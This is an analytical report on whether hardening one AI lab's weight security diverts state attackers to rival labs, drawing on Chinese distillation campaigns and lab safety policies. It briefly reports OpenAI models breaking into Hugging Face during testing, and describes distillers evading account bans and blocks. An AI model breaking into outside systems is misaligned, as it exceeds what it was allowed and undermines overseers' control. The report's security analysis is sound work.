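An attacker can want both a good model and things that only one company has. Suppose a state values the general abilities of lab A's model at 6 and A's customer records at 4. If lab B's model has 90% of the value of A's general abilities and the state has no interest in B's records, stealing from B is worth 5.4 and stealing from A is worth 10. The substitution ratio is 5.4/10, or 0.54, although the two models are almost equally good.

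Such combinations may be common, because a thief who can reach a lab's weights can often reach its other assets. Banerjee thinks anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the lab's research secrets already. He suggests that a state might get only one chance, since labs would improve their security after a theft, though he wouldn't be surprised if a state got many. With only one chance, a state choosing between two similar models would do better to pick the lab whose other assets it wanted more.

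An attack on a single lab is weak evidence that the attacker wanted only that lab. Suppose investigators initially think an attacker is equally likely to be company-tasked or capability-seeking. Suppose also that company-tasked attackers always target one lab, and that 60% of capability-seeking attackers begin with just one. After seeing an attack on one lab, the investigators should raise their estimate that the attacker is company-tasked from 50% to 62.5%. But outsiders usually see only part of an operation. If the investigators can't see attacks on the other labs, as is likely for a security company that monitors only its own customers, they should raise their estimate by less.

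If the same group attacked two labs, that would be stronger evidence that it wants any frontier model rather than a particular company's. But the group could be a contractor with a separate order for each lab, perhaps from bureaus that don't know about each other.

The files that intruders look for once they are inside are better evidence of whether they wanted this particular company. Intruders who ignore the model and go straight to one customer's records would clearly not have been satisfied with a rival's weights. But if they take only the weights, they could have wanted either this company's model or any frontier model, because an army that wants to study its opponent's model would copy the same file as a state that wants any good model.

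Contractors make orders still harder to trace. The FBI notes that they give the Chinese government plausible deniability, and *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers* describes hackers who worked both at the ministries' direction and on their own initiative. Even an investigator who identified the company behind an attack might not know whether the company had a customer at the time.

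Investigators sometimes find the orders, but it can take years. i-Soon attacked the New York publication's website in December 2016, and US prosecutors made public their account of Wang's order more than eight years later.

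## Have attackers moved from one lab to another?

No theft of a frontier lab's weights has been publicly confirmed, so there is no direct public evidence of what a thief does when one lab becomes harder to rob. The nearest evidence comes from distillation. Chinese companies have copied skills from several American labs' models by asking them questions through accounts, and the labs have tried to stop them. If a company turned to Google because Anthropic had shut it out, that would be displacement, meaning a move to another lab because the first became a harder target.

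### How distillation works

In the simplest form of distillation, a company writes questions about a skill it wants, collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to imitate the good ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a small academic example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

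*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes other uses of the stronger model. It can write out its reasoning, remove errors from training data or grade the weaker model's work during reinforcement learning. Almost any model can check that 1 + 2 = 3, but only a very capable one can judge whether a large program still works after conversion to another programming language. A company that loses access to the best model could therefore easily replace it for only some of this work.

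A developer can't steal a whole model through distillation, as Toner told the Senate in April 2026. It can use distillation to speed up or skip some phases of its own training. A company that loses access to Claude loses one input to its training and can continue, but a state that fails to steal Claude's weights has no model to run.

### The February 2026 disclosure

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

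| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to politically sensitive questions that would satisfy censors |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use in long tasks, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding in long tasks, and using and coordinating tools |

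Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that these exchanges contained 150–400 billion tokens. CNAS points out that even a third of this would far exceed the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. But DeepSeek had less than 1% of the exchanges, or about 1.4–3.8 billion tokens if its exchanges were of average length. Claude's answers probably mattered much more to MiniMax and Moonshot than to DeepSeek.

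Anthropic considers long tasks, tool use and coding Claude's most distinctive strengths. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly wanted these abilities, so they may have chosen Claude because rival models were worse at them. DeepSeek could probably have found another model to grade answers or rewrite sensitive replies.

One campaign changed its target, but only to a newer model from the same lab. Anthropic released the model while MiniMax was still collecting answers, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to it.

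When a lab blocked companies, they also tended to respond first by trying to get back in. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* notes that within hours, new accounts replaced the ones Anthropic had banned. It also cites OpenAI's complaint to a House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions.

### The September 2026 advisory

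The advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued on September 8, 2026 gives the most detailed public account of who copied from whom. The table shows which American models the agencies accused each company of using. The entry for Z.AI follows the summary in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Company | Claude (Anthropic) | GPT (OpenAI) | Gemini (Google) | Grok (xAI) |
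|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moonshot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MiniMax | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Alibaba | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| StepFun | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Z.AI | Yes | Yes | – | – |

Each of the six companies used Claude and at least one other lab's models. This looks more like taking from several labs at once than moving between them.

The agencies also described systems that automatically changed routes when a provider blocked requests. Several cloud companies sell access to the same model, so a distiller can change suppliers and still be copying from OpenAI. A change of route therefore doesn't necessarily mean displacement. But SecureWorld adds that some of the companies managed requests to many models through one central system, which would make changing labs almost as easy as changing suppliers.

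The advisory's dates are too imprecise to establish who moved from one lab to another, or when. The NSA, CISA and FBI say DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period the advisory gives.

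Moonshot's history shows why the order of events matters. According to the agencies, it used GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2, which came out in July 2025, and a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3, which came out a year later. That could look like a move from OpenAI to Anthropic. But Fable 5 had just taken the lead on Epoch's index, so Moonshot had a good reason to want it whatever OpenAI's defences were like. (GPT-4o was more than a year old when K2 came out, so Moonshot apparently didn't always insist on the newest model.)

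Moonshot disputes part of this. In July, the company denied that K3 owed its performance to distillation and credited its own changes to the model's design, according to *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (陳, 2026).

#### What did the Chinese government know?

According to SecureWorld, the agencies only inferred that the Chinese government knew of the campaigns, and presented no direct evidence that it had directed or coordinated them. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

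At least some Chinese officials knew of the accusations before September. AsiaOne reports that US Commerce Department officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, and that the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. In its documents, the Chinese government encourages companies to use distillation but doesn't tell them to distill American models.

Toner asked in April whether the companies were coordinating, with or without the government's help. Anthropic found that the three campaigns it detected used similar methods, which CNAS takes as a sign of possible coordination. Another explanation is that the companies might have been customers of the same resellers. If they were coordinating, one company could concentrate on Claude while another concentrated on GPT, and either might switch targets for reasons unrelated to a lab's defences.

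### Moonshot's turn to Google and Meta

Up to September, the evidence mostly showed companies copying from several labs at once and following new releases. Better evidence that attackers had moved from one lab to another appeared in November. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, relays a Reuters report that Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. 陳 gives the same reason, that training data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had become harder to get.

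The timing fits. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes new safeguards that Anthropic announced in October. One prevents users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which makes Claude's reasoning harder to extract. But Anthropic had been adding defences since at least February, and 陳 doesn't give a date for Moonshot's change, so the change may have begun before October.

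Google wasn't an entirely new target either. The NSA, CISA and FBI had already listed Gemini 2.5 Pro and other Google models among Moonshot's sources. With Gemini 4 Argon, Google had also caught up a good deal in October, so Moonshot might have wanted more of Gemini's answers even if Anthropic and OpenAI had changed nothing.

Moonshot's use of Meta's models is harder to explain this way. At the end of July, Meta's best model was weaker than Moonshot's own Kimi K3. A company with a free choice would have little reason to learn from a weaker model, unless it wanted a particular skill or Meta had improved a great deal since. This is therefore the best sign that the other labs' defences pushed Moonshot away, but it is only one company's behavior, and Reuters' sources were anonymous.

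Z.AI's experience suggests that other labs' models weren't a full replacement. The company missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If Gemini had served Z.AI as well as Claude and GPT, the company could have switched and kept to its schedule.

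The delay may have other causes. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model Z.AI released instead, and training a model that large can easily go wrong. New US limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas chips could push the release into 2027, but they took effect only on November 19, so they probably don't explain why Z.AI was already late.

A company blocked by one American lab can turn to a Chinese model instead of another American one. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model, others can distill from the Chinese model. Z.AI, for example, could download Moonshot's Kimi K3 and generate as many answers as its chips allowed. Better defences at Anthropic could therefore send some companies to Moonshot's free models without increasing distillation from Google's.

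### How much do these companies depend on distillation?

When a lab blocks a company that relies heavily on distillation, the company has to find another source, but one that gets only a small benefit may not bother. The US agencies and Toner disagree about how large the benefit is, as do other sources. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. AsiaOne reports that two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and thought engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed.

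ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is an exception. Stan (2026) reports in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that the company's founder forbade researchers to distill rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. This gives some support to both sides, because ByteDance could build models without copying, but its founder apparently expected to fall behind companies that did copy.

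Nobody outside the companies can measure the effect of distillation directly. CNAS says researchers would have to train the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't help much. Chinese models are closest to American ones in areas such as programming, where distillation may work best, but that may be because Chinese developers put most of their effort there.

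Given this uncertainty, Toner's view that distillation helps but probably isn't the main factor seems the most reasonable. It also fits what happened in November, when the defences appear to have slowed Z.AI down, though the company still released a smaller model.

### What data would settle it?

The best test would compare each company's requests to every lab before and after one lab tightened its defences. The table gives an invented example for a single company.

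| Lab | Weekly requests before lab A's change (millions) | Weekly requests after (millions) | Change (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | −4 |
| B | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| C | 1 | 1.5 | +0.5 |

Lab A lost 4 million requests and lab B gained 2 million, so the diversion ratio from A to B appears to be 50%. The ratio from A to C is 12.5%. The company either dropped the remaining 37.5% of those requests or got answers elsewhere, perhaps from a free model.

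But if B released a better model in the same week, some of its new requests would have come anyway. We could estimate how many by looking at a second company that had never used A's models. If that company's requests to B rose by a third, the first company's would probably have risen from 3 million to 4 million without any change at A. Displacement would then account for only 1 million of B's 2 million new requests, and the ratio would be 25%.

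Real counts would be harder to interpret because labs can count only the requests they recognise. If A's new defences led the company to hide its requests better, A would record a fall even if the company sent just as many. B might also record a false increase. Anthropic shares the warning signs it finds with other labs, so another lab may start catching old campaigns just after Anthropic has tightened its defences, which would look exactly like displacement.

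Some defences might not cause any visible change. The agencies advised labs to make their answers slightly less useful to suspected distillers without telling them. A company that didn't notice would keep sending requests to the same lab, even though the defence was working.

The published totals can't support such a test. Anthropic's count of suspicious exchanges rose about 12-fold, from 16 million in February to nearly 200 million in September, a figure 陳 also gives. That hardly suggests that companies were abandoning Claude. But Anthropic was also accusing more companies, seven instead of three according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Anthropic's detection may also have improved.

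The labs could do better by pooling their records. Each lab sees only part of a campaign, and CNAS notes that cloud companies' privacy promises can keep a lab from seeing even some requests to its own models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already share some information. But Toner said their lawyers advise them to limit this sharing in case it breaks competition law, and she asked the Justice Department to make clear that they may cooperate. To test for displacement, the labs would need to share weekly counts for each suspected company and the dates when they changed their defences.

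### Would a weight thief behave the same way?

Changing labs is far cheaper for a distiller than for someone stealing weights. If tokens cost an average of $10 per million, the 150–400 billion tokens in Anthropic's February disclosure would have cost $1.5–4 million at full price. Lawfare reports that Chinese users of resold Claude access pay as much as 70–90% less than official prices. At those discounts, the total for all three companies would be between $150,000 and $1.2 million. On RAND's scale, a routine state operation can cost up to $10 million, and much of that work would be useless against a different lab.

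A distiller can also try Gemini briefly and go back to Claude if the answers are worse, while a weight thief has to commit to a target in advance and may have orders that name the company. These differences suggest that weight thieves would change labs less readily than Moonshot did.

On the other hand, a distiller has to react quickly when a lab blocks it because it needs a steady supply of answers, while an intelligence service needs to steal the weights only once and may be able to wait. It could keep trying the same lab for years, or target several labs from the start and take whichever weights it reached first. Neither would count as displacement, though in the second case the service would still get another lab's weights if better security kept it out of one.

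Finally, labs can defend weights in ways they can't defend answers. They sell answers, so every safeguard against distillation risks turning away honest customers, as Toner warned. No customer needs a copy of Claude's weights, so Anthropic could make them much harder to steal without losing sales. A thief would then face a much larger obstacle than the ones that led Moonshot to turn to Google and Meta.

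## What does securing one lab achieve while a rival stays exposed?

Suppose Anthropic made its weights much harder to steal while OpenAI's stayed as exposed as they are now. How much theft Anthropic would prevent would depend on the mix of attackers and on whether those attackers would have targeted both companies anyway.

### If the attacker gets one attempt

All the numbers in this example are invented. Lab A's weights are worth 100 more to an attacker than the attacker's best alternative. An attempt on either lab succeeds 10% of the time, so an attempt on A has an expected gain of 10. Lab A then cuts the chance of a successful attempt on it to 4%, while lab B changes nothing. The attacker makes one attempt, on whichever lab offers the higher expected gain.

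| Attacker | Expected gain before | Expected gain after | Target after | Chance of a theft after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is a perfect substitute (ratio 1) | 10 | 10 | B | 10% |
| B's weights are half as useful (ratio 0.5) | 10 | 5 | B | 10% |
| Tied to A (ratio 0) | 10 | 4 | A | 4% |

The first attacker moves to B and loses nothing. The second also moves, because a 10% chance of getting 50 is better than a 4% chance of getting 100. It is as likely to steal a model as it was before, but that model is worth half as much to it. The third attacker has no other lab to move to.

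An attacker moves to B if the substitution ratio is higher than A's risk divided by B's, which is 0.4 here. This limits what A can achieve alone. Once A's risk has fallen to 5%, the second attacker has moved to B, so cutting the risk more, even to 1%, has no further effect on that attacker.

The example also assumes that attempts are free. If each attempt costs the attacker 6, all three attackers would have found theft worthwhile before A's improvement. Afterwards, only the first would, because 5 and 4 are both less than 6. Better security at A can therefore stop some attackers completely, even if they would have accepted B's weights as a less valuable substitute had attempts been free.

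### Mixing the attackers

A lab doesn't know which kind of attacker it will face, so the next table shows the average result for three possible mixes of attackers, again with free attempts.

| Ratio 1 | Ratio 0.5 | Tied to A | Average gain after | Chance of a theft after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 8.9 | 9.4% |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 7.3 | 8.8% |
| 20% | 30% | 50% | 5.5 | 7.0% |

Before A's improvement, the attackers' average gain was 10 and the chance of a theft was 10% in every row. In the middle row, the improvement cuts the average gain by 27% but cuts the chance that one of the labs loses its weights by only 12%.

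The result would look much better to A. Suppose the attackers in the middle row who had no preference used to split evenly between the labs. A's own risk falls from 7.5% to 0.8%, while B's rises from 2.5% to 8%. A's security team could truthfully report that it had cut the company's risk by almost 90%, although most of that risk had moved to B.

### If the attacker can try every lab

A large intelligence service may not have to choose between labs, because on RAND's scale a leading cyber power runs many routine operations a year and could assign a team to each lab. Better security at A then wouldn't divert attackers to B, since a team would already be targeting B. B's weights would affect the value of securing A only because an attacker that has them gains less from also stealing A's.

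The attacker for whom B is a perfect substitute gains 100 if either theft succeeds, and nothing more if both do. Before A's improvement, both attempts fail 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so the expected gain is 19. Afterwards, both fail 86.4% of the time (0.96 × 0.9), so the expected gain is 13.6. For the attacker with a ratio of 0.5, the table's figures are based on the assumption that A's model can do everything B's can, so B's weights are useful only if the attempt on A fails.

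| Attacker | Gain before, attacking both | Gain after, attacking both | Reduction | Reduction with one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio 1 | 19 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Ratio 0.5 | 14.5 | 8.8 | 5.7 | 5 |
| Tied to A | 10 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Against the first attacker, A's improvement goes from worthless to almost as valuable as it is against an attacker that wants only A's weights. The 0.6 difference comes from the rare cases where A prevents a theft but the attacker gets B's weights anyway.

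These cases are rare only because B is also hard to steal from. Suppose instead that an attempt at either lab succeeds 90% of the time, and A cuts its risk by the same proportion, to 36%. The chance of success then falls from 90% to 36% for an attacker that needs A's weights, but only from 99% to 93.6% for one that would take either lab's. If OpenAI and Anthropic are at or below level 3, these numbers may be closer to the truth for a top-priority operation by a leading state.

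Securing one lab also helps less when there are more rivals. If five interchangeable labs each have a 10% risk of theft, an attacker that tries them all has an expected gain of 41. If one lab cuts its risk to 4%, the gain falls only to 37.

The calculation treats the attempts as independent, but Brundage points out that AI companies often use some of the same software and so share its security risks. In the extreme case, the attacker succeeds at A only when it also succeeds at B. Its expected gain is then 10 both before and after A's improvement, as if it had only one attempt.

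Both versions of the example can apply to the same state, which may have enough ordinary teams for every lab but only one good enough for a top-priority operation. If A improved its security, it would still face the ordinary team assigned to it, and the state might send its best team to B.

### Rivals in the labs' own safety policies

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a policy on the dangers of their most capable models, and each policy makes some allowance for rivals that do less.

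#### Google DeepMind

The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 17, 2026) recommends a security level, based on RAND's scale, for each of several dangerous capabilities. Google believes these recommendations would be "of limited social utility" unless all frontier developers follow them.

Google recommends security level 4 for a model that can fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams at a similar cost, but stresses that the whole field must adopt that level. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress. Google expects this acceleration to come from models combined with a lab's way of working, so the weights alone would be less useful to a thief.

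For a model that could greatly assist cyberattacks, Google recommends only "2+", which is level 2 with added protection against insiders and well-funded non-state attackers. It accepts that states might want such a model, but thinks defenders could adapt to a theft and that stronger security would hold back innovation too much.

Google may also judge a model's security adequate if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. In the example, A could leave its risk at 10% because B's is also 10%. That would do no harm if the only attacker had one attempt and no preference between the labs. But an attacker who would only target A would keep an expected gain of 10, which A could have cut to 4. If every lab followed this rule, no lab would have to improve before the others did.

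#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 15, 2025) lets the company adjust its safeguards against a danger if it can rigorously confirm that another company has developed or released a model that poses the same high level of danger without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

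Fortune (2025) reported that this provision drew criticism when OpenAI published it. The provision doesn't mention stolen weights, but OpenAI elsewhere counts security controls among its safeguards. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a high capability in any of the three main categories (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) triggers security controls.

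Suppose lab A used such a provision to let its risk rise from 4% back to 9%, still below B's 10%. An attacker with one attempt and no preference between the labs would have an expected gain of 10 either way, so A could argue that overall risk hadn't changed. But the expected gain would rise from 4 to 9 for an attacker tied to A, and from 13.6 to 18.1 for one trying both labs for interchangeable weights. Whether A could honestly claim to meet OpenAI's first condition would depend on which attackers it expected.

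The provision may not last. OpenAI announced on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. OpenAI was still using the framework on September 1, when its *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first model with a "Critical" level of cyber capability.

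#### Anthropic

When Anthropic rewrote its policy on February 24, 2026, it dropped its promise to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the company didn't lower any of its existing protections.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security at roughly RAND's level 4 is now among the industry-wide recommendations, for models that could replace scarce experts in creating new biological or chemical weapons and for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

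Anthropic's reason is that if a careful developer paused alone, it might leave the field to the developers with the weakest protections. It acknowledges that this situation hasn't arisen yet. Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had launched the "moonshot" security projects in its plan.

Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on what its competitors do:

- If it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay its work if necessary, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
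- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, again delaying if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything.

In the example, the first commitment applies when B's weights are a poor substitute for A's, and the second applies when B is also well protected. Neither applies when B is close behind and easy to steal from, though Anthropic still has its own plan in that case and may choose to do more. An attacker with one attempt can also switch targets most easily then, so the policy follows the logic of displacement fairly closely. The policy makes less sense against a state that attacks every lab, because securing A is then still valuable even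 if B is poorly secured.

### Why hardening one lab might be futile

Brundage half-jokingly uses the term "security doomers" for people who think labs can't keep out sophisticated states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He disagrees with them but sets out their case. A defender has to protect a complicated system with many suppliers, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. No lab is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in general ability, so a state that fails at one lab has another good target.

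Security also slows the lab that adopts it, because fewer employees can work with the weights or help solve research problems. Brundage thinks a company couldn't accept a measure that halved its speed or drove its researchers to a competitor.

The argument is most serious if A's precautions slow its progress so much that B takes the lead. The best model in the world is then at the lab that is easier to rob. Suppose B's weights become worth 100 while A's are worth 50. An attacker with one attempt can then expect to gain 10 by targeting B, as much as it could before A took any precautions.

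A state can also get some of a model's skills through distillation, without stealing any weights. OpenAI predicts in its cybersecurity action plan that frontier hacking skills won't stay limited to a few American labs for long.

The first part of the futility argument is correct for an attacker with one attempt and no preference between labs, but it is much weaker for other attackers. The evidence that attackers switch between labs comes from distillation, and switching is far harder for a weight thief than for a distiller.

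OpenAI's experience in 2026 partly tests the claim about speed. In July, during testing, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then tightened security in its research systems and said this caused great cost and delays. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. Its new monitoring required about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

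Yet OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and took the lead on Epoch's index. A lab can apparently slow down substantially on its own without immediately falling behind. But OpenAI slowed down mainly to contain its own models, and keeping out a state's best hackers could slow a lab down much more. OpenAI's lead was also only 2 points, so a slightly longer pause might have left Anthropic ahead.

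### What one lab can still protect

Securing one lab helps protect those of its assets that have no equivalent elsewhere. Suppose an attacker values A's model at 60 and A's customer records and unpublished research at 40. B's model would be just as good, but B's records would be useless to the attacker. If A improves its security, an attacker with one attempt moves to B and gives up A's records and research, so its expected gain falls from 10 to 6.

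A can claim credit for protecting its company-specific assets only if it has secured its records and research as well as its weights. Locking up the weights in a data centre does little for customer data that employees handle on other systems. Brundage doubts that labs can afford to protect most research secrets.

#### A lead over rivals

Better security at A is also worthwhile when A has something its rivals lack. If A's internal model can automate much of AI research and B's can't, B's weights are no substitute, and A's better security reduces the attacker's expected gain from 10 to 4. A's lead may last only until B catches up, but a theft could be most dangerous during those months.

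Google's position seems weakest when one lab is ahead. It wants the whole field to adopt level 4 for models that can automate research, but the first lab to build such a model would for a while be the only one with weights like that to steal. B's poor security would then matter much less than A's. Anthropic's commitment for when it is in the lead covers this case better.

A lab may learn that it has such a lead only a few weeks before it needs the protection. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that securing weights would take years. A lab that waited until its rivals were clearly behind would have to stop work while it built its defences, and might lose its lead. Brundage argues that labs should develop the technology to protect weights even if some weights may not be worth protecting. There will always be some that are, such as those of models that cost billions of dollars or were trained on very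 sensitive data.

#### Delay

The timing of a theft matters even if a state will eventually succeed somewhere. Suppose the state makes one attempt a year at each of A and B, either lab's weights would satisfy it, and each lab's risk stays constant from year to year. A's improvement would then raise the average wait for the first success from 5.3 years to 7.4 years and lower the chance of a theft within three years from 47% to 36%.

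A delayed theft is no less valuable to the attacker, because by then the labs will probably have better models to steal. The delay helps only if others use the extra time, for instance to fix software flaws that a stolen model could find, or to improve security at B.

#### Helping the rival

Once A has reduced its own risk to 4%, it may achieve more by helping B than by improving its own security further. The table compares these two options, assuming the attacker would accept either lab's weights.

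| Next step | Expected gain with one attempt | Expected gain attacking both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 13.6 |
| A cuts its risk from 4% to 1% | 10 | 10.9 |
| B cuts its risk from 10% to 4% | 4 | 7.8 |

Companies don't normally spend money on a competitor's security, but A can help cheaply by publishing what it learns. Brundage suggests that governments could subsidise research into protecting weights, and that companies could each work on part of the problem and publish the results. He compares this to countries helping others secure their nuclear weapons, since almost nobody benefits from a stolen one. He wants stealing a model to cost much more than building an equivalent one. A state that could build its own would then have little reason to steal from either lab.

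A can also warn B about an attacker it has detected. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. In *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), the Forum's director told a House subcommittee that all six have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. If a warning halved B's risk from 10% to 5%, an attacker that switched from A to B would have an expected gain of 5 instead of 10. xAI isn't a member, so it might not have received the warning if an attacker that would be satisfied with Grok targeted it instead.

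The provisions about rivals in the labs' policies mostly let a lab do less when its rivals do, but they could also help by giving it a reason to improve its security when a rival does. If OpenAI found a cheap way to make its weights much safer, Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match it, and Google would find it harder to justify its own security by pointing to OpenAI's.
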